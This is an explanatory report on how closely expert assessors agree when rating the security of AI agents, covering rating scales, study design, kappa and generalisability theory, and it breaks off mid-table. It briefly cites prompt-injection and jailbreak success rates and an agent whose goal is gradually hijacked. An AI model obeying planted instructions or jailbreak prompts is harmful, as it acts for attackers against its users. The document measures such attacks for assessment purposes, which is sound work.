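# Agreement between expert assessors of AI security: kappa, alpha and when to re-review

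## Ordered security ratings and what agreement between assessors means

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who rate the same things independently give the same ratings. Psychologists, physicians and researchers who code texts have measured it for decades, because a diagnosis or grade is of little use to others if it depends on who gave it. Experts who assess the security of AI systems face the same problem. For example, they may rate how well an AI agent resists prompt injection. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as e-mail or a database, and prompt injections are instructions that an attacker has planted in a document the agent reads. Attack tests help, but an expert still has to weigh the results and pick a level. If a second expert would have picked a different level, the rating reflects the first expert's judgement as well as the system's security,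 and nobody can separate the two from one expert's ratings alone.

In a typical assessment, an assessor gathers evidence such as configuration files, logs, attack results and documentation. The system has a list of controls, each a security property that gets its own rating. For each control, the assessor compares the evidence with a rubric, which describes what every level requires, and chooses a level. A formula then combines the levels into a score. The same levels always produce the same score, so differences between assessors arise when they read the evidence and choose levels.

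A unit is whatever receives a rating and counts as one case in the statistics: a control, a vulnerability, a model's answer or a whole system. It helps to check which unit a published figure refers to. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), for instance, eight participants rated 25 threats to a payment protocol, but the agreement figures describe severity bands that the researchers derived from those ratings. An ordinal scale has levels in a known order with unknown distances between them. Level 3 is better than level 2, but the step between them may differ in size from the step from 0 to 1. Ratings are independent when each assessor chooses a level without knowing the other's choice or having discussed the control, though both may work from the same evidence. If assessor B sees A's ratings first, a match may show only that B deferred to A.

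### Five levels: AITBM

AITBM, the AI Trust Benchmarking and Maturity Framework, is a free, open scheme for scoring AI systems. According to its *Resources* page, it is a volunteer project led by the Taiwan chapter of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The specification, dated June 2026, contains 21 sub-metrics, each a control in the sense above. Robustness, fairness, transparency and privacy have four each, and containment, which concerns whether an agent stays within its permissions and its identity, has five. Some of the sub-metrics, such as demographic parity, are not security properties in the narrow sense.

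All 21 share the levels 0 (absent), 1 (minimal), 2 (partial), 3 (substantial) and 4 (comprehensive), and each has its own description of what a level requires. AITBM's *The 21 AI security sub-metrics* sets out one rubric in full, for agent identity, which concerns whether a system can prove which agent is acting. In paraphrase:

| Level | Name | What the system does about agent identity |
|---|---|---|
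| 0 | absent | Verifies nothing and accepts any identity |
| 1 | minimal | Uses basic API keys; agents do not verify one another |
| 2 | partial | Uses identity tokens with some verification, but no cryptographic binding |
| 3 | substantial | Binds identities cryptographically; they persist only to a limited extent between sessions |
| 4 | comprehensive | Has a full public-key infrastructure or equivalent, continuous attestation and an audit trail nobody can alter |

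The ratings have a clear order, but the distances between them are unknown. Moving from no checks to API keys may stop more real attacks than moving from a rating of 3 to 4, or far fewer.

The rubric also allows two careful assessors to score the same agent differently. Level 4, for example, has several requirements. Suppose an agent has the infrastructure and the attestation, but an administrator can edit its logs. One assessor follows the text strictly and gives 3, while another considers the logs a minor matter and gives 4. A third may give 3.60, because AITBM records scores to two decimals. That allows 401 possible scores, but the table describes only five levels and doesn't explain how 3.60 differs from 3.50. The framework's claim that two assessors will reach the same number therefore needs testing, which is easier with whole levels.

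The levels then pass through several formulas. After a conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 (dividing by four does it), weighted means turn the sub-metrics into five axis scores, with weights that depend on the type of system. A further weighted sum gives one figure for the system's intrinsic strength, V. With R for the operational risk of the deployment and C for confidence in the evidence, the final score from 0 to 10 is

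ERS = 10 × (R / C) × [0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − V)], with a cap at 10.

ERS stands for Effective Risk Score, and a higher score means higher risk. The 0.15 is a floor that keeps the score above zero even for a system with perfect ratings. AITBM writes this floor as α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient discussed later.

R also depends on judgement, because it uses assessors' scores for four features of the deployment: autonomy, exposure to untrusted input, potential for cascading damage, and difficulty of repair. A multiplier rises with the number of features scored above 0.75, from 1.15 for two to 1.35 for three and 1.60 for all four. If two features are clearly high and two assessors score a third at 0.74 and 0.76, they agree for practical purposes, but the second assessor's operational risk is about 17% higher.

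### Three levels: AIVSS

OWASP has its own scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, and AITBM's comparison with AIVSS in June still used that version. Assessors score one vulnerability in one agent at a time. They start from the vulnerability's CVSS base score, the 0-to-10 severity score commonly used for software vulnerabilities, and then rate ten amplification factors, which are features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging: autonomy, tools, natural-language control, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, persistent memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification.

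Each factor has only three levels: 0.0 (none or not present), 0.5 (partial or limited) and 1.0 (full or unconstrained). For autonomy, 0.0 means that a human is always in the loop, 0.5 that the agent commits actions alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical paths, and 1.0 that it does so in production or in critical systems. High is bad here, whereas in AITBM's rubrics high is good, so anyone who sets ratings from the two side by side has to reverse one of them first. The score is

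AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × T] × M.

T depends on how mature the known exploits are. It is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a proof of concept exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. M is another ordered judgement, based on the strength of mitigations. It is 1.00 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

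One of OWASP's own examples shows how a half-point difference on one factor can change a rating. An attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant. The CVSS base score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5, so the result is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, just inside the High band that begins at 7.0. The example scores self-modification at 1.0 because the agent updates its own goal state. But the rubric reserves 1.0 for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or generate or execute code, and gives 0.5 to agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration. A second assessor could reasonably choose 0.5, which would lower the score to 6.7 and the rating to Medium. In the tool-misuse example, where the base score is 9.4, the same half-point difference moves the score by only 0.03 and doesn't change the rating.

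OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, meaning that equal differences in score need not be equal differences in risk, and it tells practitioners not to average them across findings. The same problem seems to arise in calculating each score, because adding up ten factors treats the step from none to partial as equal to the step from partial to full, and a step in opacity as equal to a step in autonomy. Weighted means of levels from 0 to 4 rest on a similar assumption. This may be tolerable in a tool for setting priorities, but it is a good reason to measure agreement on the levels assessors chose, before a formula combines them.

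### Two assessors, 20 controls

In the running example, two assessors, A and B, independently rate 20 controls of one AI agent from 0 to 4. The data are invented. Each cell gives the number of controls with that pair of ratings, so the 1 in row 2, column 3 means that A rated one control 2 and B rated it 3.

| | B: 0 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
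| **A: 1** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **A: 2** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **A: 4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total for B** | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The assessors gave the same level to the 13 controls on the diagonal (2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 1). Exact agreement, the share of units on which the assessors match, is therefore 13/20, or 65%. They differ by one level on six controls. On the remaining one, A gives 4 (comprehensive protection) and B gives 1 (minimal protection). Real ratings can show a similar pattern. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors using a scale from 0 to 3 matched on 60.0% of 30 control ratings and came within one level on 96.7%.

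The totals don't show the disagreement. A's ratings average 1.95 and B's 1.90. With equal weights and R equal to C, AITBM's formula gives risk scores of 5.86 for A and 5.96 for B. The scores are close because the differences mostly cancel out. A rated three controls higher, by five levels in total, and B rated four higher, by four levels in total. The control that A rated 4 and B rated 1 has almost no effect on the final score, though it's the one an engineer would most want to hear about.

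Some of the 13 matches may also be luck. Two people who picked levels at random, each level equally often, would match on average on a fifth of the units if there were five levels and on a third if there were three. *Summary of MAADCAP Statistics* (Wong, 2020) illustrates this with random ratings for five raters and ten questions. It comes from a project in which cyber experts rated how advanced analytics must be to detect particular attack techniques. On the first question, three of the five random ratings were 4 and one was 5, which could be mistaken for near-consensus. A figure of 65% therefore means little until it is corrected for the matches expected by chance.

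### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

Wong distinguishes consensus from consistency, which people often confuse. Consensus, which this report calls agreement, means that raters apply the levels of the rubric in exactly the same way. Consistency means that each rater sticks to a personal reading of the scale, so that raters order the units alike even where their levels differ. If B always rates one level below A, their rankings of the controls match perfectly and any correlation between their ratings is 1, but their exact agreement is zero.

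A steady gap like this is called a severity difference, which means that one assessor is stricter than the other. "Severity" here does not refer to the severity of a vulnerability. Whether the gap does harm depends on what the ratings are for. If a team only wants to know which controls to repair first, either assessor's ratings will do. But if no control may fall below level 2, every control that A rates 2 passes with A and fails with B. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same point about a different kind of rating: choosing the highest and lowest units requires consistency, while selecting against a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Security assessment often uses fixed scores, so it usually needs absolute agreement.

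Unlike scattered disagreements, a steady difference in severity also shifts the final score. If R again equals C and A's ratings give an intrinsic strength of 0.60, the risk score is 4.9. If B rates every control one level lower, the strength falls to 0.35 and the score rises to 7.0, which moves the system from AITBM's lower-risk tier to its medium one. A and B in the running example have no such steady gap. Under the level-2 rule, A passes 13 controls and B passes 12, and they disagree on whether three of the controls pass.

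Reviewers on a real panel can rank systems consistently without agreeing on the scores. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), expert reviewers scored the output of several AI systems. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.443. Yet the reviewers ranked the systems in much the same order, with what the paper calls excellent consistency. The paper attributes the gap to some reviewers being consistently more generous than others. That probably explains part of it, but the consistency statistic describes the panel's average scores, which are always more reliable than a single reviewer's, so the two figures would have differed somewhat anyway.

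*How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings* uses "reliability" to mean how well ratings distinguish the units being rated, which is different from agreement. If nearly every control of a system deserves a 3 and both assessors write 3 almost everywhere, they agree very well, but their ratings show almost nothing about which controls are stronger.

A rating is accurate if it matches the true state of the control, and two assessors can agree on an inaccurate one. For example, both might give a 3 after reading a test report that found almost no successful prompt injections, when the testers had used only old attacks that the model's developer had already trained it to refuse. Their agreement is then no evidence that the agent resists newer attacks. Shared evidence, shared training and a badly worded rubric all produce errors of this kind, and no agreement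 statistic can detect them. When one rater departs from the group, Wong advises finding out why, since that rater may have misread the rubric or may know something that the others do not.

Disagreement does set an upper limit on accuracy. If each control has one correct level, then wherever A and B differ, at least one of them is wrong. In the running example they differ on seven controls, so at most 33 of their 40 ratings (82.5%) can be correct. The true share could be lower, even zero.

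## Planning an independent double rating

Comparing two ratings of a control makes sense only if both assessors rated the same system, understood the rating levels and didn't influence each other. The planner therefore has to follow a fixed order: freezing the system, choosing the controls, training the assessors, collecting sealed ratings with the evidence and reason for each, and then comparing them. The planner also has to decide whether the assessors share one evidence file or run their own tests, because the agreement figure means something different in each case.

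### Freezing the system

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being assessed. VentureBeat reported, citing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If one assessor tested the first setup and gave a 4 while another tested the second and gave a 1, both could be right about the system they tested.

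The assessors need a written record of the exact model version, system prompt, temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), tools, permissions, safeguards and any documents the agent can read. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists retry rules and time limits as further sources of variation. If the agent has persistent memory, someone has to restore the same saved state before each assessor's tests. Otherwise the first assessor's attacks could change the system that the second rates.

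Hosted models can change during an assessment. After researchers published a set of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), the success rate of one attack method on GPT models fell to about 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the drop to likely safety patches. If the provider offers no fixed version, both assessors can test during the same few days and run a few identical attacks at the start and the end. This should reveal a large change, but not a small one. If the model changes halfway, it's safest to start again. AITBM likewise caps its score for how fresh the evidence is when the base model has been swapped, however recent the assessment.

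### Choosing the controls

The assessors should rate every control on the framework's list, or a random sample if the list is too long. Picking the controls with the clearest evidence would raise agreement, but the figure wouldn't show how well assessors agree on the rest. They should also check that the controls are likely to span several levels. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the reliability coefficient for one dimension, safety calibration, was only 0.60 because nearly all the AI models scored close to the maximum, which left little real variation to detect. Low agreement between raters wasn't the cause.

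Some controls won't apply, such as a control on document store poisoning when the agent has no document store. AITBM drops such a sub-metric and rescales the remaining weights, so deciding whether a control applies can change the score as much as rating it can. Suppose an axis has four equally weighted sub-metrics, and both assessors rate three of them 3. If A marks the fourth as inapplicable and B gives it 0 because they consider it applicable but absent, the axis averages 3.00 for A and 2.25 for B.

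The simplest remedy is to settle applicability from the frozen description of the system before the rating starts. If the assessors have to decide it themselves, they should record it as a separate yes-or-no judgement with its own agreement figure. Neither "not applicable" nor "not enough evidence" should ever be coded as 0, and "not enough evidence" needs its own code.

### Training the assessors

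Before the real ratings, the assessors practise on controls from another system, compare their levels and discuss why they differ. These practice items don't count towards the agreement measurement, because the assessors have already discussed them.

Written descriptions of the levels may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, which concerns search dog handlers, reports that a list of benchmarks was insufficient for at least some raters and suggests frame-of-reference training, in which raters study model examples of each level until they share one idea of the scale. Seniority does not replace training. In *Grant Peer Review*, reviewers with training picked the correct scale values 74% of the time, compared with 35% for reviewers without it, and experience had no direct influence.

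*Effect of standardized training* comes closest to rating from an evidence file, because its raters judged the risk of bias in medical trials. The researchers randomly assigned four inexperienced raters to minimal or intensive training and compared their judgements of 56 trials with those of experienced raters. Weighted kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient that penalises larger disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 across the rubric's items after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. However, each group had only two raters, and other results are mixed. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes an experiment with eight surgeons in which a video about common rating errors had no effect on reliability. None of these studies involved AI security, so we can only guess how much training would help there.

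Some teams set an entry test for raters. In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, trainees had to rate at least six practice sessions and reach an average intraclass correlation above 0.70 with a lead rater before they could rate alone. The intraclass correlation is the share of rating variance due to real differences between units. One student never qualified and contributed no ratings. An entry test seems sensible for security assessors too, but the agreement figure then applies only to people who passed. The test also pulls assessors towards the lead rater's interpretation of the rubric, including any mistakes in that interpretation.

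### Collecting sealed ratings

Each assessor then works through the controls alone, ideally in a different random order so that fatigue doesn't affect the same controls. For every control, the assessor records the level, the evidence for it (such as a log entry or a line of configuration) and a sentence or two of reasoning. A third person holds the ratings until both sets are complete.

The assessors' reasons are most useful where their ratings differ. In the running example, A rated one control 4 and B rated it 1. Their reasons would show whether B found a successful attack that A never saw, or whether both saw it and A considered it harmless. Assessors may change their minds after comparing notes, but the first ratings stay on file, and the statistics of independent agreement should use only those.

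### One evidence file or two

If both assessors receive the same evidence file, the study measures agreement in judgement, meaning whether they choose the same level from the same facts. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, a pilot of a scheme for prioritising vulnerabilities, used fixed information sheets for this purpose.

If each assessor runs their own tests, the measured agreement reflects the whole procedure, including where the assessors look, how good they are at attacking the system and how lucky they get. *Assessing independence in mobility activities in trauma care* describes the same design in rehabilitation. After a 30-minute rest, a second rater who didn't know the first result retested the patient under similar conditions.

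Assessors who gather their own evidence can give very different ratings even if they would agree about every piece of it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025, compared attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from an existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that experts developed for this model succeeded 81%. The agent would have looked much safer to an assessor who ran only the existing suite. The model is now old, but attackers still adapt to the system they are targeting.

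A shared file is better for finding out whether a rubric is clear. But if clients will normally hire one assessor to do everything, agreement from a shared file will probably overstate how well a second assessor would reproduce the result.

A crossed design can give both figures. A and B each gather evidence and rate from their own file, then rate from the other's. Suppose A gave a 4 and B a 1. If A also gives a 1 after reading B's file, the difference came from the evidence. If A still gives a 4, the two read the same evidence differently. However, A has now seen both files and is no longer a fresh reader. Two further assessors, each given only one of the files, would give a clearer answer but require more assessor time.

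### Variation between runs

Identical tests can give different results because language models usually choose their words partly at random. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would almost always have produced a success. The rate of only 80% suggests that some attacks hardly ever work on this agent while others work occasionally. Two assessors who each try once with an attack that works occasionally can easily see different results.

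Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the standard formula for this. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.07, and the rubric allows level 3 only if ten attempts all fail, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 0.52. Two assessors who each run ten attempts and apply the rubric identically would still give different levels about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48). A value of 7% is realistic, since VentureBeat reports a 7.03% success rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without safeguards.

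Assessors also need to report success rates for the same number of attempts, because otherwise two assessors could report different rates for the same system and both be correct. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a 0.2% probability that attackers succeed against Claude Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% probability that they succeed within 15.

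In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. Even at temperature 0, which should remove nearly all the randomness, 5% to 12% of the requests did. Some of this variation came from the language model that judged the answers, and much of it concerned ambiguous requests, especially about copyright.

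Totals seem steadier. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attack cases on an agent three times. The totals were similar each time, and the number of successful attacks was identical across runs in 16 of 30 risk categories. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), the standard deviation of the success rate over three runs ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points across six combinations of model and scenario. However, steady totals offer little assurance here, because assessors rate individual controls and may have only a few test cases for each.

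If both assessors work from a shared log, they can't disagree because of chance differences between runs. If they gather their own evidence, someone can repeat assessor A's tests unchanged several times to see how much the results vary by chance. If A's and B's results differ by much more than that, it suggests that their tests or skill differ. The logs should contain the agent's full outputs as well as the success counts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't sufficient for a reanalysis.

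Repeats use up a budget that could pay for more kinds of attack. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average success rate as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

for n tasks with T runs each, where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. With the total nT fixed, only the first term depends on how the runs are split, and it shrinks as n grows. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. A single run per task, though, leaves no way to tell luck from a real difference. A few repeats of each attack look like a reasonable compromise, with more for controls near the boundary between two levels.

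### Splitting the variance of the ratings

Generalisability theory estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a set of ratings. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) traces it to a 1972 work by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. When every assessor rates every control of one system, each rating is a sum:

rating = overall average + control effect + assessor effect + residual.

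The control effect reflects how strong the control is, and the assessor effect reflects how much more strictly one assessor rates than the other. The residual is everything else, such as an assessor's particular reading of one control, luck in testing and mistakes. The method treats the levels as equally spaced numbers. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, this is usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced levels, so it's harder to justify for the three levels of AIVSS.

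In the running example, the residual variance is 0.39, half the variance of the differences between A's and B's ratings. The variance of the controls' average ratings is 1.24, which includes half of the residual variance (0.20), so about 1.05 is left for the controls themselves. The estimate for the assessors is slightly below zero (−0.02) and is usually set to zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) points out that a negative estimate means the design can't separate the component from noise, and the component may still exist. Two assessors are in any case too few for a good estimate of how much assessors in general differ in severity.

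For n assessors, the reliability of the average ratings is

G = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_res²/n),

where σ_c² is the variance of the controls and σ_res² the residual variance. This gives 0.73 for one assessor, 0.84 for two, 0.89 for three and 0.91 for four, so each further assessor buys less. The one control with a 4 and a 1 accounts for 9 of the 15 points of squared difference between A and B. Settling that single case would help more than hiring a third assessor for all 20 controls.

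### One system or several

The units in this calculation are the controls of one agent, so a coefficient of 0.73 means that one assessor can largely tell that agent's strong controls from its weak ones. It is not evidence that A and B would rank different systems in the same order. If an agent has no identity checks and excellent logging, those two controls are easy to tell apart, but two competing agents might have true averages of 2.1 and 2.3, which are harder to tell apart.

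With a residual variance of 0.39, one assessor's average over 20 controls has a standard error of √(0.39/20), or 0.14. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the assessor would rank those two agents in the wrong order about one time in six. This estimate is optimistic because one mistaken belief, such as that an agent runs in a sandbox, can raise ten ratings at once. Assessor A might also favour systems with a familiar design, and data from one system isn't enough to distinguish this preference from general leniency.

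A study that can answer the ranking question needs several systems, with both assessors rating the same controls of each. Stanford AIMS Lab's formula, with systems in place of models and controls in place of test items, is then

G = σ_s² / [σ_s² + σ_sc²/n_c + σ_sa²/n_a + σ_res²/(n_c × n_a)].

Here n_c and n_a are the numbers of controls and assessors. The variance σ_s² comes from real differences between systems, σ_sc² from systems having different strong and weak controls, and σ_sa² from assessors favouring different systems. With invented values of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.05 for these, and 0.40 for the residual, the results are:

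| | 1 assessor | 2 assessors | 4 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 controls** | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| **40 controls** | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Two assessors on 20 controls produce as many ratings as one assessor on 40, and here they give higher reliability (0.78 against 0.74). If σ_sa² were only 0.01, one assessor on 40 controls would be slightly more reliable (0.87 against 0.85). These figures treat the controls as a sample from a longer list. If the 20 controls are the whole list, σ_sc²/n_c counts as real differences between systems, and the coefficient for two assessors rises from 0.78 to 0.86. These coefficients apply to ranking systems. For a fixed pass mark, differences in severity also count as error.

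The formula doesn't include the number of systems because adding systems doesn't make any one system's score more reliable. Multiple systems are needed to estimate σ_s² and σ_sa², though, and the estimates would be very rough with only two or three. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used the writing of 30 people, with two human raters. The equivalent here would be 30 systems, which few security teams would have the resources to assess twice.

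### Rating the same evidence again

When each assessor rates each control only once, the residual includes both stable differences in how A and B read a control and each person's day-to-day inconsistency. A later re-rating can separate the two. The assessor rates the same stored evidence in a new order, without seeing the old ratings, after enough time to forget most of them (researchers who tested CVSS ratings waited nine months). Running new tests on the live system instead would bring back the variation between runs.

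Suppose A and B each re-rate the 20 controls and each moves six of them by one level. The mean squared difference between an assessor's first and second ratings is then 6/20, or 0.30. Between A and B it was 15/20, or 0.75. If memory of the first ratings doesn't influence the second and neither assessor's standards have drifted, inconsistency within each assessor accounts for 0.30 of the 0.75, or 40%. The other 60% comes from stable differences between A and B, which a clearer rubric or more training has the best chance of reducing.

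## Computing Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa for two assessors

Once A and B have both handed in their sealed ratings, their 13 matches out of 20 need something to compare with. How often would they have matched if neither had looked at the evidence? Cohen's kappa makes this comparison. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two raters and unordered categories, according to Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*. The formula is

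κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most it could have been.

"Chance" has a specific meaning here. Imagine writing A's 20 ratings on one pack of cards and B's on another, shuffling both packs, and dealing each control one card from each. Both assessors keep their own distribution of levels but assign the levels blindly. A gave a 0 to 3 of the 20 controls and B gave it to 2, so the chance that a control gets a 0 from both is 3/20 × 2/20. Adding up all five levels gives

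p_e = (3×2 + 4×6 + 6×6 + 5×4 + 2×2) / 400 = 90/400 = 0.225,

κ = (0.65 − 0.225) / (1 − 0.225) = 0.425/0.775 = 0.548.

The shuffled packs would match on an average of 4.5 of the 20 controls, which leaves 15.5. A and B matched on 13, or 8.5 more than expected by chance. Dividing 8.5 by 15.5 gives a kappa of 0.55. Kappa is 1 when the assessors agree on every control, 0 when they match only as often as the shuffled packs would on average, and negative when they match less often than that.

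The shuffled packs are only a benchmark, since real assessors who are unsure about a control don't draw a level at random. *The dependence of chance-corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* (van Oest, 2023) lists several others, including the S-coefficient, which treats every level as equally likely, and Scott's pi, which uses one pooled distribution for both assessors. For A and B, these coefficients are 0.563 and 0.546, so the choice of benchmark makes little difference here.

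### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa depends only on whether two ratings match, so it treats the control that A rated 4 and B rated 1 the same as one rated 4 and 3. If B had given that control a 3, that disagreement, the largest in the data, would have shrunk from three levels to one. Yet kappa would have fallen slightly, from 0.548 to 0.547, because B's new distribution makes chance matches a little more likely. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS* describes the same problem with a five-category scale for rating how hospital staff treat inpatients, where two neighbouring positive ratings count as no closer than a positive and a negative one.

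Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the coefficient so that disagreements can carry different penalties. Weighted kappa is

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average penalty over the controls, and D_e is the average penalty after shuffling. The penalty is the gap between the two levels under linear weights and the square of that gap under quadratic weights. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

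| Gap between levels | Controls observed | Controls expected by chance | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |

With linear weights, the observed penalties total 9, or 0.45 per control, and the expected penalties total 26.2, or 1.31 per control. Linear kappa is 1 − 0.45/1.31 = 0.656. With quadratic weights, the observed and expected penalties average 0.75 and 2.74 per control, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.75/2.74 = 0.726.

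Many papers and programs use credits between 0 and 1 instead of penalties. On a five-level scale, a one-level gap gets a credit of 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic ones. Credits and penalties give the same weighted kappa because the scaling cancels out.

The control rated 4 and 1 accounts for 9 of the 15 units of squared disagreement but only 3 of the 9 units of linear disagreement. If B had given that control a 3, linear kappa would have been 0.733 and quadratic kappa 0.873. One control out of 20 can move quadratic kappa by about 0.15, so anyone who reports quadratic kappa should also say how many controls had large gaps between the two ratings.

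A single coefficient can't show which pattern of disagreement produced it. Fifteen one-level gaps would also add up to 15 units of quadratic disagreement, although A and B would match on only five controls. Quadratic kappa would stay about the same if their overall distributions did.

The order of the levels in the software is also worth checking. Some programs sort text labels alphabetically, which turns AITBM's scale into absent, comprehensive, minimal, partial, substantial. The gap between 4 (comprehensive) and 1 (minimal) then counts as a single level. In the running example, linear kappa is 0.648 instead of 0.656, and quadratic kappa is still 0.726 to three decimals, so nobody would notice the mistake from the result. Entering the levels as the numbers 0 to 4 avoids the problem.

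### Linear weights and pass marks

Linear weights have a simple interpretation if a rating is going to decide whether a control passes. When A gives a 4 and B gives a 1, they disagree about passing if the pass mark is 2, 3 or 4. The linear penalty of 3 is the number of pass marks in dispute. For each possible pass mark, one can reduce the five-level table to pass or fail and calculate an ordinary kappa:

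| Lowest passing level | Controls in dispute | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.773 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.659 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.444 |
| Sum | 9 | 0.45 | 1.31 | |

The sums are the two numbers that gave linear kappa, so linear kappa is an average of the four pass-or-fail kappas, weighted by expected disagreement. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) attributes this result to Vanbelle and Albert. A and B agree fairly well on whether a control offers any protection and less well on what deserves a 4, though each gave only two 4s. If a contract requires at least level 2 everywhere, the most relevant figure is the kappa of 0.681 in the row for that threshold.

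Linear weights treat every boundary between levels as equally important, which may not suit the purpose of the assessment. Cohen's formula accepts other penalties, so a team that cares most about the boundary between 1 and 2 could count it three times. The observed disagreement would then be 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75, the expected disagreement 2.25, and weighted kappa 0.667. That's close to the linear figure here, but it wouldn't be if the assessors had disagreed mainly about that boundary.

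### Quadratic weights and the intraclass correlation

With quadratic weights, the expected disagreement has a simple form:

D_e = s_A² + s_B² + (m_A − m_B)²,

where s² is the variance of an assessor's ratings and m their mean. For A and B this is 1.4475 + 1.29 + 0.0025 = 2.74. Quadratic kappa therefore compares the squared differences between the assessors with the spread of their ratings, much as an intraclass correlation does. Fleiss and Cohen established the connection in 1973, in *The equivalence of weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient as measures of reliability*. The equivalence is approximate and improves with more units. In the running example, splitting the variance gave a reliability of 0.73 for a single assessor, and quadratic kappa is 0.726. Reporting both as if they were independent evidence of agreement would be misleading.

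Quadratic kappa, like an intraclass correlation, treats the levels as equally spaced. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) notes that some critics consider this a mistake for human ratings. The levels are unequally spaced in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates how ready various AI governance mechanisms are, from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative), and uses quadratic weights to compare the ratings with a second rater's. Level 2 means roughly two to three years away and level 3 roughly five to ten, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 probably involves more years than one between 1 and 2, but it gets the same penalty. Standard linear weights also assume equal spacing. Quadratic weights further assume that a gap of two levels is four times as bad as a gap of one.

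Warrens proved that quadratic kappa doesn't depend on how often the raters agree on the middle level if the number of levels is odd and one rater uses them symmetrically (on a 0–4 scale, as many 0s as 4s and as many 1s as 3s). In one of his invented five-level tables, adding ten agreements on the middle level raises exact agreement from 40% to 55% but leaves quadratic kappa at 0.775.

A and B don't meet the condition exactly, but they come close enough to show the effect. Suppose they rate 20 more controls and both give every one of them a 2:

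| | Original 20 controls | With 20 more agreed 2s |
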